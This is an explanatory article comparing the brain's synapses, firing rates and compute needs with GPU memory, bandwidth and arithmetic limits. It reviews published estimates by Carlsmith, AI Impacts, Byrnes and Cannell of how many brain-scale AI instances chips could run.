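# The hardware cost of running many brain-scale neural networks: synapses per GPU, inference throughput and the number of AI instances

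## Synapses, parameters and the three limits of a GPU

The hardware cost of running a brain-scale neural network is the amount of computing equipment needed to run a network about as large as a human brain at a useful speed. It matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because training a model and running it are separate expenses. A developer trains a model once, on a large stock of chips, and can then use those chips and others to run copies of it. If one copy needs a thousand chips, the first AI system able to do a person's work will exist in small numbers for some time, but if one chip can run several copies, there could be millions almost at once. Published estimates differ by many powers of ten, largely because researchers count different things.

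The chips discussed here are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), a term people now use loosely for any data-centre chip built to run neural networks. Comparing a GPU with a brain requires some anatomy, some arithmetic and a convention for converting between synapses and parameters.

### Neurons, synapses and firing rates

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of the voltage change as a single number, the synaptic weight.

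The usual count of neurons in the human brain, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the data and found that so small a sample can only place the average between about 73 and 99 billion, at 95% confidence. The one other count he could find by the same method, on five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. About 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum. An error of a quarter in the neuron count hardly affects hardware estimates, which depend much more on the number of synapses, a figure neuroscientists know less well.

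The best measurements cover only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, Tang and colleagues (2001) measured synapse density under an electron microscope in samples from five young men's brains, multiplied it by the volume of the tissue, and got an average of 164 trillion synapses. Pakkenberg and colleagues (2003), in *Aging and the human neocortex*, give about 150 trillion. Estimates for the rest of the brain are almost entirely extrapolation. In *Scale of the Human Brain*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, starts from 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex and notes that the neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. If synapses are distributed in proportion to either volume or energy use, the whole brain has between 1.3 and 2.3 times as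 many as the neocortex, or 180 to 320 trillion.

Higher figures are common. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) puts the total at about 10¹⁵, from 100 billion neurons with up to 10,000 connections each. That applies a figure for well-connected cells to every neuron in the brain. Most neurons are cerebellar granule cells with only a handful of synapses, while a single Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have 200,000. AI Impacts suspects the same error behind a popular figure of 700 trillion, which multiplies all 100 billion neurons by the 7,000 synapses of an average neocortical neuron. For the cortex alone, *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, lists 360 trillion, but its curators could not find the count per neuron behind this figure in the cited source. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the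 product of neurons and synapses per neuron because each synapse belongs to two cells. If the figure per neuron doesn't include both incoming and outgoing connections, halving makes the total too low by a factor of two.

Newer microscopy suggests the total could be somewhat higher than the older counts. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 0.41 synapses per cubic micrometre in one human cortical area and cites 0.49 in another. AI Impacts gives the neocortex a volume of roughly 1,000 cubic centimetres, which at those densities would hold 400 to 500 trillion synapses. That figure is better treated as an upper limit, because not all of the volume is as dense as the sampled layers. A total of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) is therefore a round number near the bottom of the range. The true total is probably two or three times higher, and 10¹⁵ is hard to reconcile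 with the measured densities.

How often synapses are active depends on how often neurons fire, and the evidence on firing rates conflicts. Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*, recorded 1,854 units (single neurons or small clusters) in 28 neurosurgical patients navigating a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 spikes per second, and the middle half of the units fell between 0.8 and 5.0. But these electrodes detect neurons by their spikes, so they miss cells that stay silent. Older recordings were more biased because experimenters pushed a single wire through the tissue until they met a vigorous cell, as *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* describes. Some researchers have suggested that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent.

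The brain's energy use offers a way to check average firing rates that doesn't depend on which cells an electrode happens to find. In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how much energy the cortex gets from glucose, how much of it goes to pumping ions back after spikes, and how much pumping one spike requires. According to AI Impacts, these estimates imply an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on brain computation for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also cites Lennie's estimate that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, although the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10 and some older estimates assume 100. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2. One spike per second is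 therefore a simple working figure that is more likely too high than too low.

Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives the number of synaptic events per second, where an event is one spike passing through one synapse. Coefficient Giving's range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. This calculation assumes that neurons that fire often have about as many synapses as those that fire rarely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* makes a similar calculation and notes that nobody has established this assumption.

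### What a weight does, and how far it resembles a synapse

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. For example, inputs of 3 and 2 with weights of 0.5 and −1 give a sum of −0.5. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, until the network's outputs are good, so the weights store whatever the network has learned.

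A weight, like a synapse, sets how strongly one unit affects another, and most neuroscientists think the brain learns mainly through changes in synapses. Beren (2022), in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning*, treats synapses as the main source of the brain's "effective parameters", but warns that sizes are not directly comparable until models perform all the tasks that animals do. People usually count one weight as one synapse-equivalent for convenience, but no experiment supports this ratio. The storage figures are at least compatible with it. One study in Coefficient Giving's report estimates that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and engineers can store a weight in 8 bits, or one byte.

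Synapses and parameters are not directly comparable, first because they are wired differently. The brain's 86 billion neurons could form about 7 × 10²¹ directed connections, and its 10¹⁴ synapses fill about one in 70 million of them. Wang and Aimone describe this pattern as locally dense and globally sparse. A standard layer of an artificial network connects every unit on one side to every unit on the other, so a weight's position in the table of weights identifies the two units it connects. In a sparse network, the computer must also store an address. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, far more than the weight itself, although many local connections could use shorter addresses. Synapses are also idle most of the time. If a synapse carries one spike per second, it is active in one out of every thousand millisecond steps. An ordinary language model uses nearly all its weights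 for every token, the unit of text (about three quarters of an English word) that it reads or writes. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and engineers call that fraction the active parameters.

Synapses also change strength as they work, depending on the recent activity of the cells on either side, over periods from less than a second to months. Each one transmits with some randomness of its own. A faithful model would need to store several numbers per synapse and keep updating them. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so they take less memory, and a thousand copies of the model can share one stored set. A thousand simulated brains that each learned from their own experience would soon need separate sets.

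However, one weight may do the work of many synapses, because a chip can reuse it. When a language model reads a text of 1,000 tokens, the chip applies the same weight at all 1,000 positions, often in parallel. A synapse is fixed in place, so the brain needs separate circuits to detect an edge on the left of the visual field and an edge on the right. A model with far fewer than 10¹⁴ weights is therefore not smaller than a brain in every sense that matters.

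### The three limits of a GPU

A GPU stores weights in memory and does arithmetic in separate circuits, so it must move each weight to those circuits before using it. This design has three limits. Memory capacity, in bytes, limits how many weights the chip can hold. Memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, limits how often it can read them. Arithmetic speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), limits how fast it can calculate, and each use of a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

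A hypothetical chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second and a speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which are round numbers close to those of real data-centre chips. At one byte per weight, it holds 100 billion weights. It can read all of them 20 times a second, so a single copy of a model that fills the memory can take 20 steps a second, where a step is one pass through all the weights (one token, for a language model). Those 20 steps use 2 trillion weights per second, but the arithmetic circuits could handle 500 trillion. With one copy running, 99.6% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused because the memory can't supply weights fast enough.

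Batching removes most of this waste. The chip reads each weight once and applies it for many instances before fetching the next. An instance is one running copy of the network with its own conversation or task. Because the instances share the weights, running ten of them takes hardly more reading than running one.

| Instances sharing the weights | Steps per second for each | Steps per second in total | Share of arithmetic in use |
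|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 4% |
| 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 100% |

Up to 250 instances, adding another adds almost no hardware cost and does not slow the others. Beyond that, the GPU's arithmetic capacity is fully used and the instances must share it, so each runs more slowly. The actual gains from running instances together are smaller, because each instance has its own working memory, which takes up space and which the chip must read separately.

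Reading from memory takes energy as well as time. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. The brain largely avoids this energy use. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, the notes of an interview for Carlsmith's report, mentions that the brain keeps long-term memory and computation in the same place, whereas a conventional computer must locate and fetch stored data. The drawback of the brain's arrangement is that a synapse can serve only one brain.

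A simulated brain would also gain less from batching than a language model does, even if every copy had identical weights. An efficient simulation reads a neuron's synapses only when that neuron spikes. If each neuron spikes once per second and each step lasts one millisecond, a given neuron fires on average in one copy out of a thousand at any step. If 250 copies were active independently, a weight fetched for one would usually be useless to the other 249.

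### Three questions about one chip

The phrase "synapses per GPU" can refer to three quantities. Let *M* be the chip's memory in bytes, *B* its bandwidth in bytes per second, *C* its speed in FLOP/s, *b* the bytes per weight, and *r* the number of times per second the network must use each weight.

Only capacity limits how many synapses fit on the chip, and the maximum is *M*/*b*. For the imaginary chip this is 100 billion, so a network of 10¹⁴ synapse-equivalents needs 1,000 chips just to hold it.

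The number of synapses a GPU can run in real time depends on *r*, the number of times per second the network must use each weight. For a single copy, it is the smallest of the memory limit *M*/*b*, the bandwidth limit *B*/(*b r*) and the arithmetic limit *C*/(2*r*). If the network uses each weight once a second, in line with average firing rates, memory sets the limit, which is again 100 billion synapses. If it must go through every weight each millisecond, without skipping idle ones, bandwidth lowers the limit to 2 billion. Considering only arithmetic at one use per second gives 500 trillion, enough for five brains of 10¹⁴ synapses, but the chip can store only a thousandth of one such brain.

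When enough instances share one set of *N* weights to keep the arithmetic units busy, each instance needs about 2*Nr*/*C* chips. Ignoring each instance's own memory and the communication between chips, 1,000 of the imaginary chips could hold one set of 10¹⁴ weights and serve 250 instances at 20 steps a second, or four chips per instance. At one step a second, the same chips could serve 5,000 instances, or five per chip. The figure of five brains per chip is therefore a meaningful average only for an operator who already owns the 1,000 chips and has thousands of instances to run on identical weights, because even a single instance needs all 1,000 chips.

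## Estimates from neuroscience of what a brain needs

To turn a count of synaptic events into a computing requirement, a researcher has to decide how much arithmetic each event involves, what else in the brain needs computing, and what the computer has to achieve. The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as reviewing, within a week, a paper submitted to *Nature*.

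Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build one, though a better design might use far fewer. He also assumes that the computer has ample memory and bandwidth, so his figures cover only a GPU's arithmetic limit.

### From synaptic events to arithmetic

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send to each other. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only if it changes those signals, so a model can leave out any chemistry that doesn't change them.

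He starts with the previous section's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, whose upper end assumes 10¹⁵ synapses. At the low end he allows one FLOP per event, because a spike is all-or-nothing and the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, with no multiplication. At the high end he allows 100 FLOP. That covers the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for anything else the simple model misses. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

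The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may update each neuron a thousand times a second even if it spikes only once, so this can take just as much computation. A simple integrate-and-fire model, which sums a neuron's inputs until they reach a threshold, takes roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes about a million. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons.

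Carlsmith is less sure about learning. His best guess is 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, partly because many of the changes involved in learning are slow, and this leaves the total in the same range. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, thought the estimate should start from ion channels instead of synapses, which would make it higher. Carlsmith adds almost nothing for the brain's other signals. Neuropeptides, for example, are large molecules that drift between cells and are released rarely. One estimate is that a nerve terminal fires about 400 times for each packet it releases.

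The microscopy described in the previous section suggests the brain has two or three hundred trillion synapses rather than 10¹⁵. With that correction, the synaptic part of the sum runs from about 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Most of the remaining spread comes from the range of 1 to 100 FLOP allowed per event, and better synapse counts can't narrow that range.

The calculation also assumes that an idle synapse requires no computation. A program that updates every synapse at every millisecond step would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, even at one operation per update. Carlsmith regards the unnecessary updates as an engineering problem, not as something the brain's abilities require. Some simulators already avoid them by updating neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrives. But an estimate of what today's chips can do has to include this kind of overhead, and the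 dispute over the low estimates is largely about whether to count it.

### The retina, the visual cortex and the laws of physics

Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that its job is to detect edges and motion. The whole brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

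However, the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of its output cells, and Carlsmith estimates, with little confidence, that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a full retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for a brain. So the estimates for one of the best understood nervous tissues differ by a factor of at least 10,000, mainly because Moravec tried to match a function and the later researchers tried to reproduce the cells' output. Reproducing the output may not require that much computation. In results that the neuroscientist Markus Meister presented in 2016, a much simpler type of model reached an 80% correlation with the cells' responses to a film. The cells' own responses to repeated showings correlated at 85 to 90%.

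Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), also estimates the whole brain's compute from the visual cortex, starting with an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2. The classifier needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise roughly ten images per second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The middle version of the estimate assumes that truly human-level classification would take 100 times more compute, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and would occupy 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by that share of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", and his low and high versions run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The agreement with the mechanistic range is therefore weak evidence, although it would take fairly extreme inputs to push the answer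 far above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Landauer's principle can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the computation a brain needs. It sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If each operation erases eight bits, an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform about 10²¹ operations per second, or about 10¹⁹ with multiplier circuits designed like today's. The limit isn't strict, because a computation can in theory avoid erasing bits. But a typical cortical spike uses over ten billion times the minimum energy for one bit, and several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far below the limit.

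Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. In 2020, reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s took about ten Nvidia V100 chips, at roughly $10,000 each. The hypothetical chip in the previous section reaches this speed on its own but doesn't have enough memory.

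### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts argues that moving information around may limit a brain-sized computer more than arithmetic does. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark for supercomputers that handle large networks of data. The machine searches a random network from one node to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. If neurons are the nodes and synapses are the links, a spike passing through a synapse corresponds to following one link. Using its own estimates of synapse numbers and firing rates, AI Impacts estimates the brain's score at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

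The comparison leaves out communication inside neurons and treats a spike as carrying no more information than one step of the search, although the exact timing of a spike may matter. A node in the benchmark also has only 32 links on average, while a neuron has several thousand. On the other hand, the brain's connections are mostly local, which should make them easier for a computer to follow than random ones. AI Impacts treats its figure as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain at the level of neurons and spikes. In 2014 the fastest machine on the benchmark, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored 2.3 × 10¹³, just inside the range for one brain. AI Impacts estimated that matching a brain's score would cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour at the prices of the time.

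Converting this score into FLOP/s is much less reliable. AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers and found that they had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link per second, which would give the brain 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But this ratio depends on how much arithmetic hardware engineers chose to install alongside the communication hardware, and many chips have far more than they can keep busy. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication capacity with that of a single V100 and found that the brain's looked similar or lower, which would make 10¹⁴ FLOP/s enough. Carlsmith describes both calculations but had not checked either.

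### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

The best-known argument for a very low requirement comes from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. He gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates assume that the method has been widely known for about three years, so programmers have had time to make it efficient.

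Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic calculation and chooses the low value at each step. He assumes 10¹⁴ synapses and thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1. He counts one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, because he finds plausible a model of cortical neurons in which synapses do little more than simple logic. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could implement it directly, without simulating neurons, and perhaps reduce the requirement by another factor of 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that figure. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, far more than this final estimate requires.

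Byrnes expects such a saving because simulating a machine takes far more computation than doing what the machine does. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes vastly longer. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. Nintendo's SNES console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it almost perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, yet rougher emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

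The example makes the saving believable, but the people who wrote those rough emulators knew what the console's chips were for and which details they could skip. Neuroscientists mostly lack that knowledge about the brain. Carlsmith describes a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor of the 1970s. They could observe and manipulate every part of it but couldn't recover a meaningful description of how it processes information. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Byrnes's discount depends on someone discovering how the brain's method works or finding an equally good one.

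His argument about memory is more unusual because he tries to estimate how much a person knows instead of counting synapses. He reckons that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of information that a language model also holds, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, would fit into about 100 gigabytes after compression, and he guesses that it holds 100 times as much of this information as any person. These figures imply about one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten gigabytes for all of it, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate ten gigabytes.

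In June 2024 Byrnes raised this to at most 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books would take three gigabytes or more. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through ten gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks that is very likely fast enough, especially since most memories lie dormant until something prompts them. But the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind of 100 gigabytes would not fit on it, and the change matters more than he allows. He kept his probabilities because he had already left a wide margin on this point, but the claim about a single card now requires the true figure to be well below 100 gigabytes.

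Byrnes's second correction may be more serious. A network usually needs more storage while it is learning than it needs for the useful information it ends up with, possibly because it has to keep track of many weak, mostly false hypotheses. Byrnes thinks that a real AGI must keep learning while it works. If so, it may need memory closer to the brain's capacity than to the compressed size of a person's knowledge. He guesses that this tracking accounts for less than 1% of synaptic events and that future programmers will find ways to avoid it.

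Byrnes also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that AI researchers will miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with scale. Next come problems nobody has thought of, and then the possibility that his memory argument is confused and an AGI needs 10 to 100 terabytes. Researchers might also settle on a needlessly complicated method in which only a small part is useful, though he doubts this would last for years. His last doubt comes from Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI hardware, who thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory.

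### Cannell's objection about sparse wiring

Replying in the comments on the post, Cannell accepts about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second but says that a GPU can't process them at its advertised speed. A GPU reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or more only when it multiplies dense matrices, which are tables of numbers with few zeros. Cannell estimates that at least nine out of ten possible connections between nearby neurons in the cortex are missing, so 10¹⁴ real synapses stored as a dense matrix need 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros. Processing that matrix 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times what Byrnes allows.

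The rate of 100 per second is far above a neuron's average firing rate, but it makes sense as the number of time steps per second, since dense hardware processes every entry at every step whether or not a spike has arrived. Cannell's figure is therefore Carlsmith's calculation with idle synapses included. A program that skipped idle synapses would avoid most of the arithmetic, but Cannell also points out that memory bandwidth would then become the limit. At one byte per synaptic event, running one brain would require reading 10¹⁴ bytes per second, the combined bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

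Storage requires even more cards. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100,000 gigabytes, which would fill more than 4,000 cards of 24 gigabytes. Together those cards would have about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than Cannell's dense calculation needs. Storing the dense table with all its zeros would take ten times as many cards. So if the computer has to hold every synapse, memory determines the number of GPUs, and the disagreement about FLOP/s hardly affects it.

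Byrnes would answer that it doesn't have to hold them. Cannell disputes that too, arguing that the more compactly a network stores information, the more computation it tends to need to run. He gives the example of three-dimensional scenes. A small neural network can store one, but it must use all its weights to work out a single point, while a larger data structure organised like an index can look the point up in a few steps. He thinks the brain is a big, sparse network that needs relatively little computation to run, and that compressing it into ten gigabytes would increase the amount of arithmetic required.

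Byrnes tested Cannell's argument against GPT-3, which is small and dense. He estimated that running it once forwards and once backwards, which he loosely equates with having one thought, takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex works on the same thought for 0.3 seconds, and the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3 and the opposite of what Cannell's argument predicts. But at two FLOP per weight, the forward pass alone takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so Byrnes's figure for both passes is too low. Cannell put GPT-3's compute at about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP and the brain's at between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹², which makes them roughly equal. The comparison also assumes that one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thought. Another commenter similarly objected that the memory estimate assumes a language model of 2022 already stored everything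 needed for human-level language.

### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some estimate what it takes to emulate a brain, meaning to run a copy of its network that behaves as the original would. Others estimate what it takes to match the brain's performance by any method. Carlsmith separates both from the question of what it would take to run a system that engineers could find through training and research. Such a system might be far less efficient than the best possible one.

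Cannell's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is an estimate of what dense hardware would need to emulate the brain's wiring, and for that purpose his criticism of the 10¹⁴ figure is sound. The estimate doesn't show that a system with human abilities must have that wiring. His argument about compact, low-compute networks is relevant to matching human performance, but it relies on examples from other kinds of computing, and the test with GPT-3 doesn't settle it. Byrnes's claim is entirely about matching performance. His count of synaptic events supports it only if a chip can reproduce whatever each event contributes with at most one operation, and his memory figure doesn't apply to a faithful copy of a brain.

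Nearly all the highest estimates are for emulation in finer detail. In 2008 the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed at each level of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation thought the necessary level lay between a network of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸, and a model of the cell's metabolism, at 10²⁵. Carlsmith notes that the method behind the rest of Sandberg and Bostrom's table would give about 10¹⁹ for spiking neurons, not 10¹⁸. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

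One high estimate, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, is based on using a separate neural network to imitate every neuron in the brain. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron would fire in response to random inputs. Its predictions were almost perfect. The result shows how much arithmetic was enough to imitate the model neuron, but not how much of that neuron's behaviour matters for thinking. A 2018 study of a different type of simulated cortical neuron predicted the voltage with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear function.

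The number of AI instances that could run soon after the first one exists depends most on how much computation is needed by the systems engineers can find, which none of these methods estimates directly. Byrnes's estimate applies only after about three years of improvement, and he leaves open how inefficient the first version will be. He cites a median forecast of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. He considers that at least 3,000 times too high, but suggests that the forecasters may have had in mind a very large language model, which could pass the site's easier test by brute force.

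The table lists the main estimates and the standard of success used for each. The memory figures for emulation assume one byte per synapse and exclude the addresses that a sparse network needs.

| Estimate | Speed required | Memory required | Method | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | At most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | At most 100 GB (originally 10 GB) | One FLOP per synaptic event; comparison with the knowledge in GPT-3 | Doing science at von Neumann's level and at human speed, after years of improvement |
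| Carlsmith, overall | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not enough; under 10% chance of needing over 10²¹ | Not estimated | Judgement across four methods | Performing any cognitive task a human brain can |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Not estimated | Arithmetic for signals between cells | Reproducing those signals well enough to perform the same tasks |
| AI Impacts | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second | Not estimated | Synapses times firing rate | Carrying as many messages between neurons as the brain does |
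| Cannell | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on dense hardware | 100 TB, or 1,000 TB with the zeros | Every entry of a dense table, 100 times a second | Running a network with the brain's wiring |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | At least 100 TB | Updating the network at each time step | Emulating a brain neuron by neuron |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | About 10²¹ FLOP/s | Not estimated | A deep network in place of each neuron | Predicting each neuron's spikes to the millisecond |

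## Calculations from chip specifications: how many synapses fit and run on one GPU

The memory, bandwidth and arithmetic speed listed on a chip's datasheet are enough to estimate how many synapse-equivalents it can hold and how many it can run in real time. For a brain-sized network, the estimate depends heavily on whether the operator runs one copy or several hundred. Jacob Cannell, who later criticised Byrnes's estimate, did an early version of this calculation in an online discussion in 2015.

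### Cannell's estimate of 2015

Cannell wrote that existing software could run about 10 million neurons and 10 billion synapses on one GPU. He had also said that 1,000 GPUs would be enough for a human-level AI, given the right software. A reader noticed that these figures didn't match, because a brain with 150 trillion synapses would need 15,000 GPUs at 10 billion synapses per GPU.

Cannell replied that an AI wouldn't have to reproduce the brain's circuits. Neurons are slow, so the brain uses very wide circuits that finish in a few steps, while a chip can run a smaller circuit through many quick steps. He also thought synapses were noisy and redundant. He guessed that highly efficient future technology would need about 10¹³ operations per second, a hundredth of what he expected from 1,000 GPUs of the time.

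He then called his figure of 10 billion synapses per GPU a gross oversimplification and replaced it with a formula:

*B* × *C* = *M* × *F* × *N*

*C* is the chip's speed in FLOP/s, *M* is the number of instances, *F* is how many times per second each instance updates, and *N* is the number of synapses in the network. The right-hand side is therefore the total number of synapse updates per second. *B* is the software's efficiency, measured in updates per FLOP the chip could perform. Cannell counts each update as one FLOP, but it takes a multiplication and an addition, which are two, so his results may be too favourable by a factor of two.

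His example is a card with a speed of 10¹² FLOP/s. It can run 100 copies of a billion-synapse network, updating each synapse 10 times per second, which makes 10¹² updates per second in total and a *B* of 1. If the card runs only one copy, it can update each synapse about 50 times per second, but the total falls to 5 × 10¹⁰ updates per second and *B* falls to 0.05. The drop is due to memory bandwidth. At four bytes per weight, reading a billion weights 50 times a second takes 200 gigabytes per second, roughly the bandwidth of a good graphics card at the time.

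By the same formula, 1,000 GPUs could run 100 copies of a network with a trillion synapses at 10 updates per second, or ten GPUs per copy. Cannell thought a network of that size and speed was "borderline plausible" as a human-level AI. He considered 10 trillion synapses at 100 updates per second more realistic. Running 100 copies of that network would take 100,000 GPUs, which gives his figure of 1,000 GPUs per brain.

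However, 1,000 cards aren't enough to run a single such brain. At four bytes per synapse, 10 trillion synapses take up 40,000 gigabytes. Cannell mentioned four gigabytes as a typical memory for a GPU, so the network would fill 10,000 cards, and a single copy on those cards would run at about 50 updates per second, half the intended speed. He therefore called the figure of 1,000 true only in an "amortized" sense, as an average over many copies. He also doubted that anyone could build the full system, since 100,000 GPUs would have exceeded the largest supercomputers of 2015 and the communication between them would have slowed it down. He thought hardware and software would have to improve before such large networks became practical, and that progress could then be sudden.

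Cannell's cost estimates depend on the same averaging. He estimated that a GPU would cost $1,000 a year, or 11 cents an hour, for someone who built a data centre from gaming cards. He had earlier used $1 an hour, which he remembered from Amazon's cloud prices. At 11 cents each, 1,000 GPUs cost $110 an hour, and his reader remarked that this would already compete with some human labour. But an operator could get that price per copy only by running all 100 copies at once, for $11,000 an hour in total.

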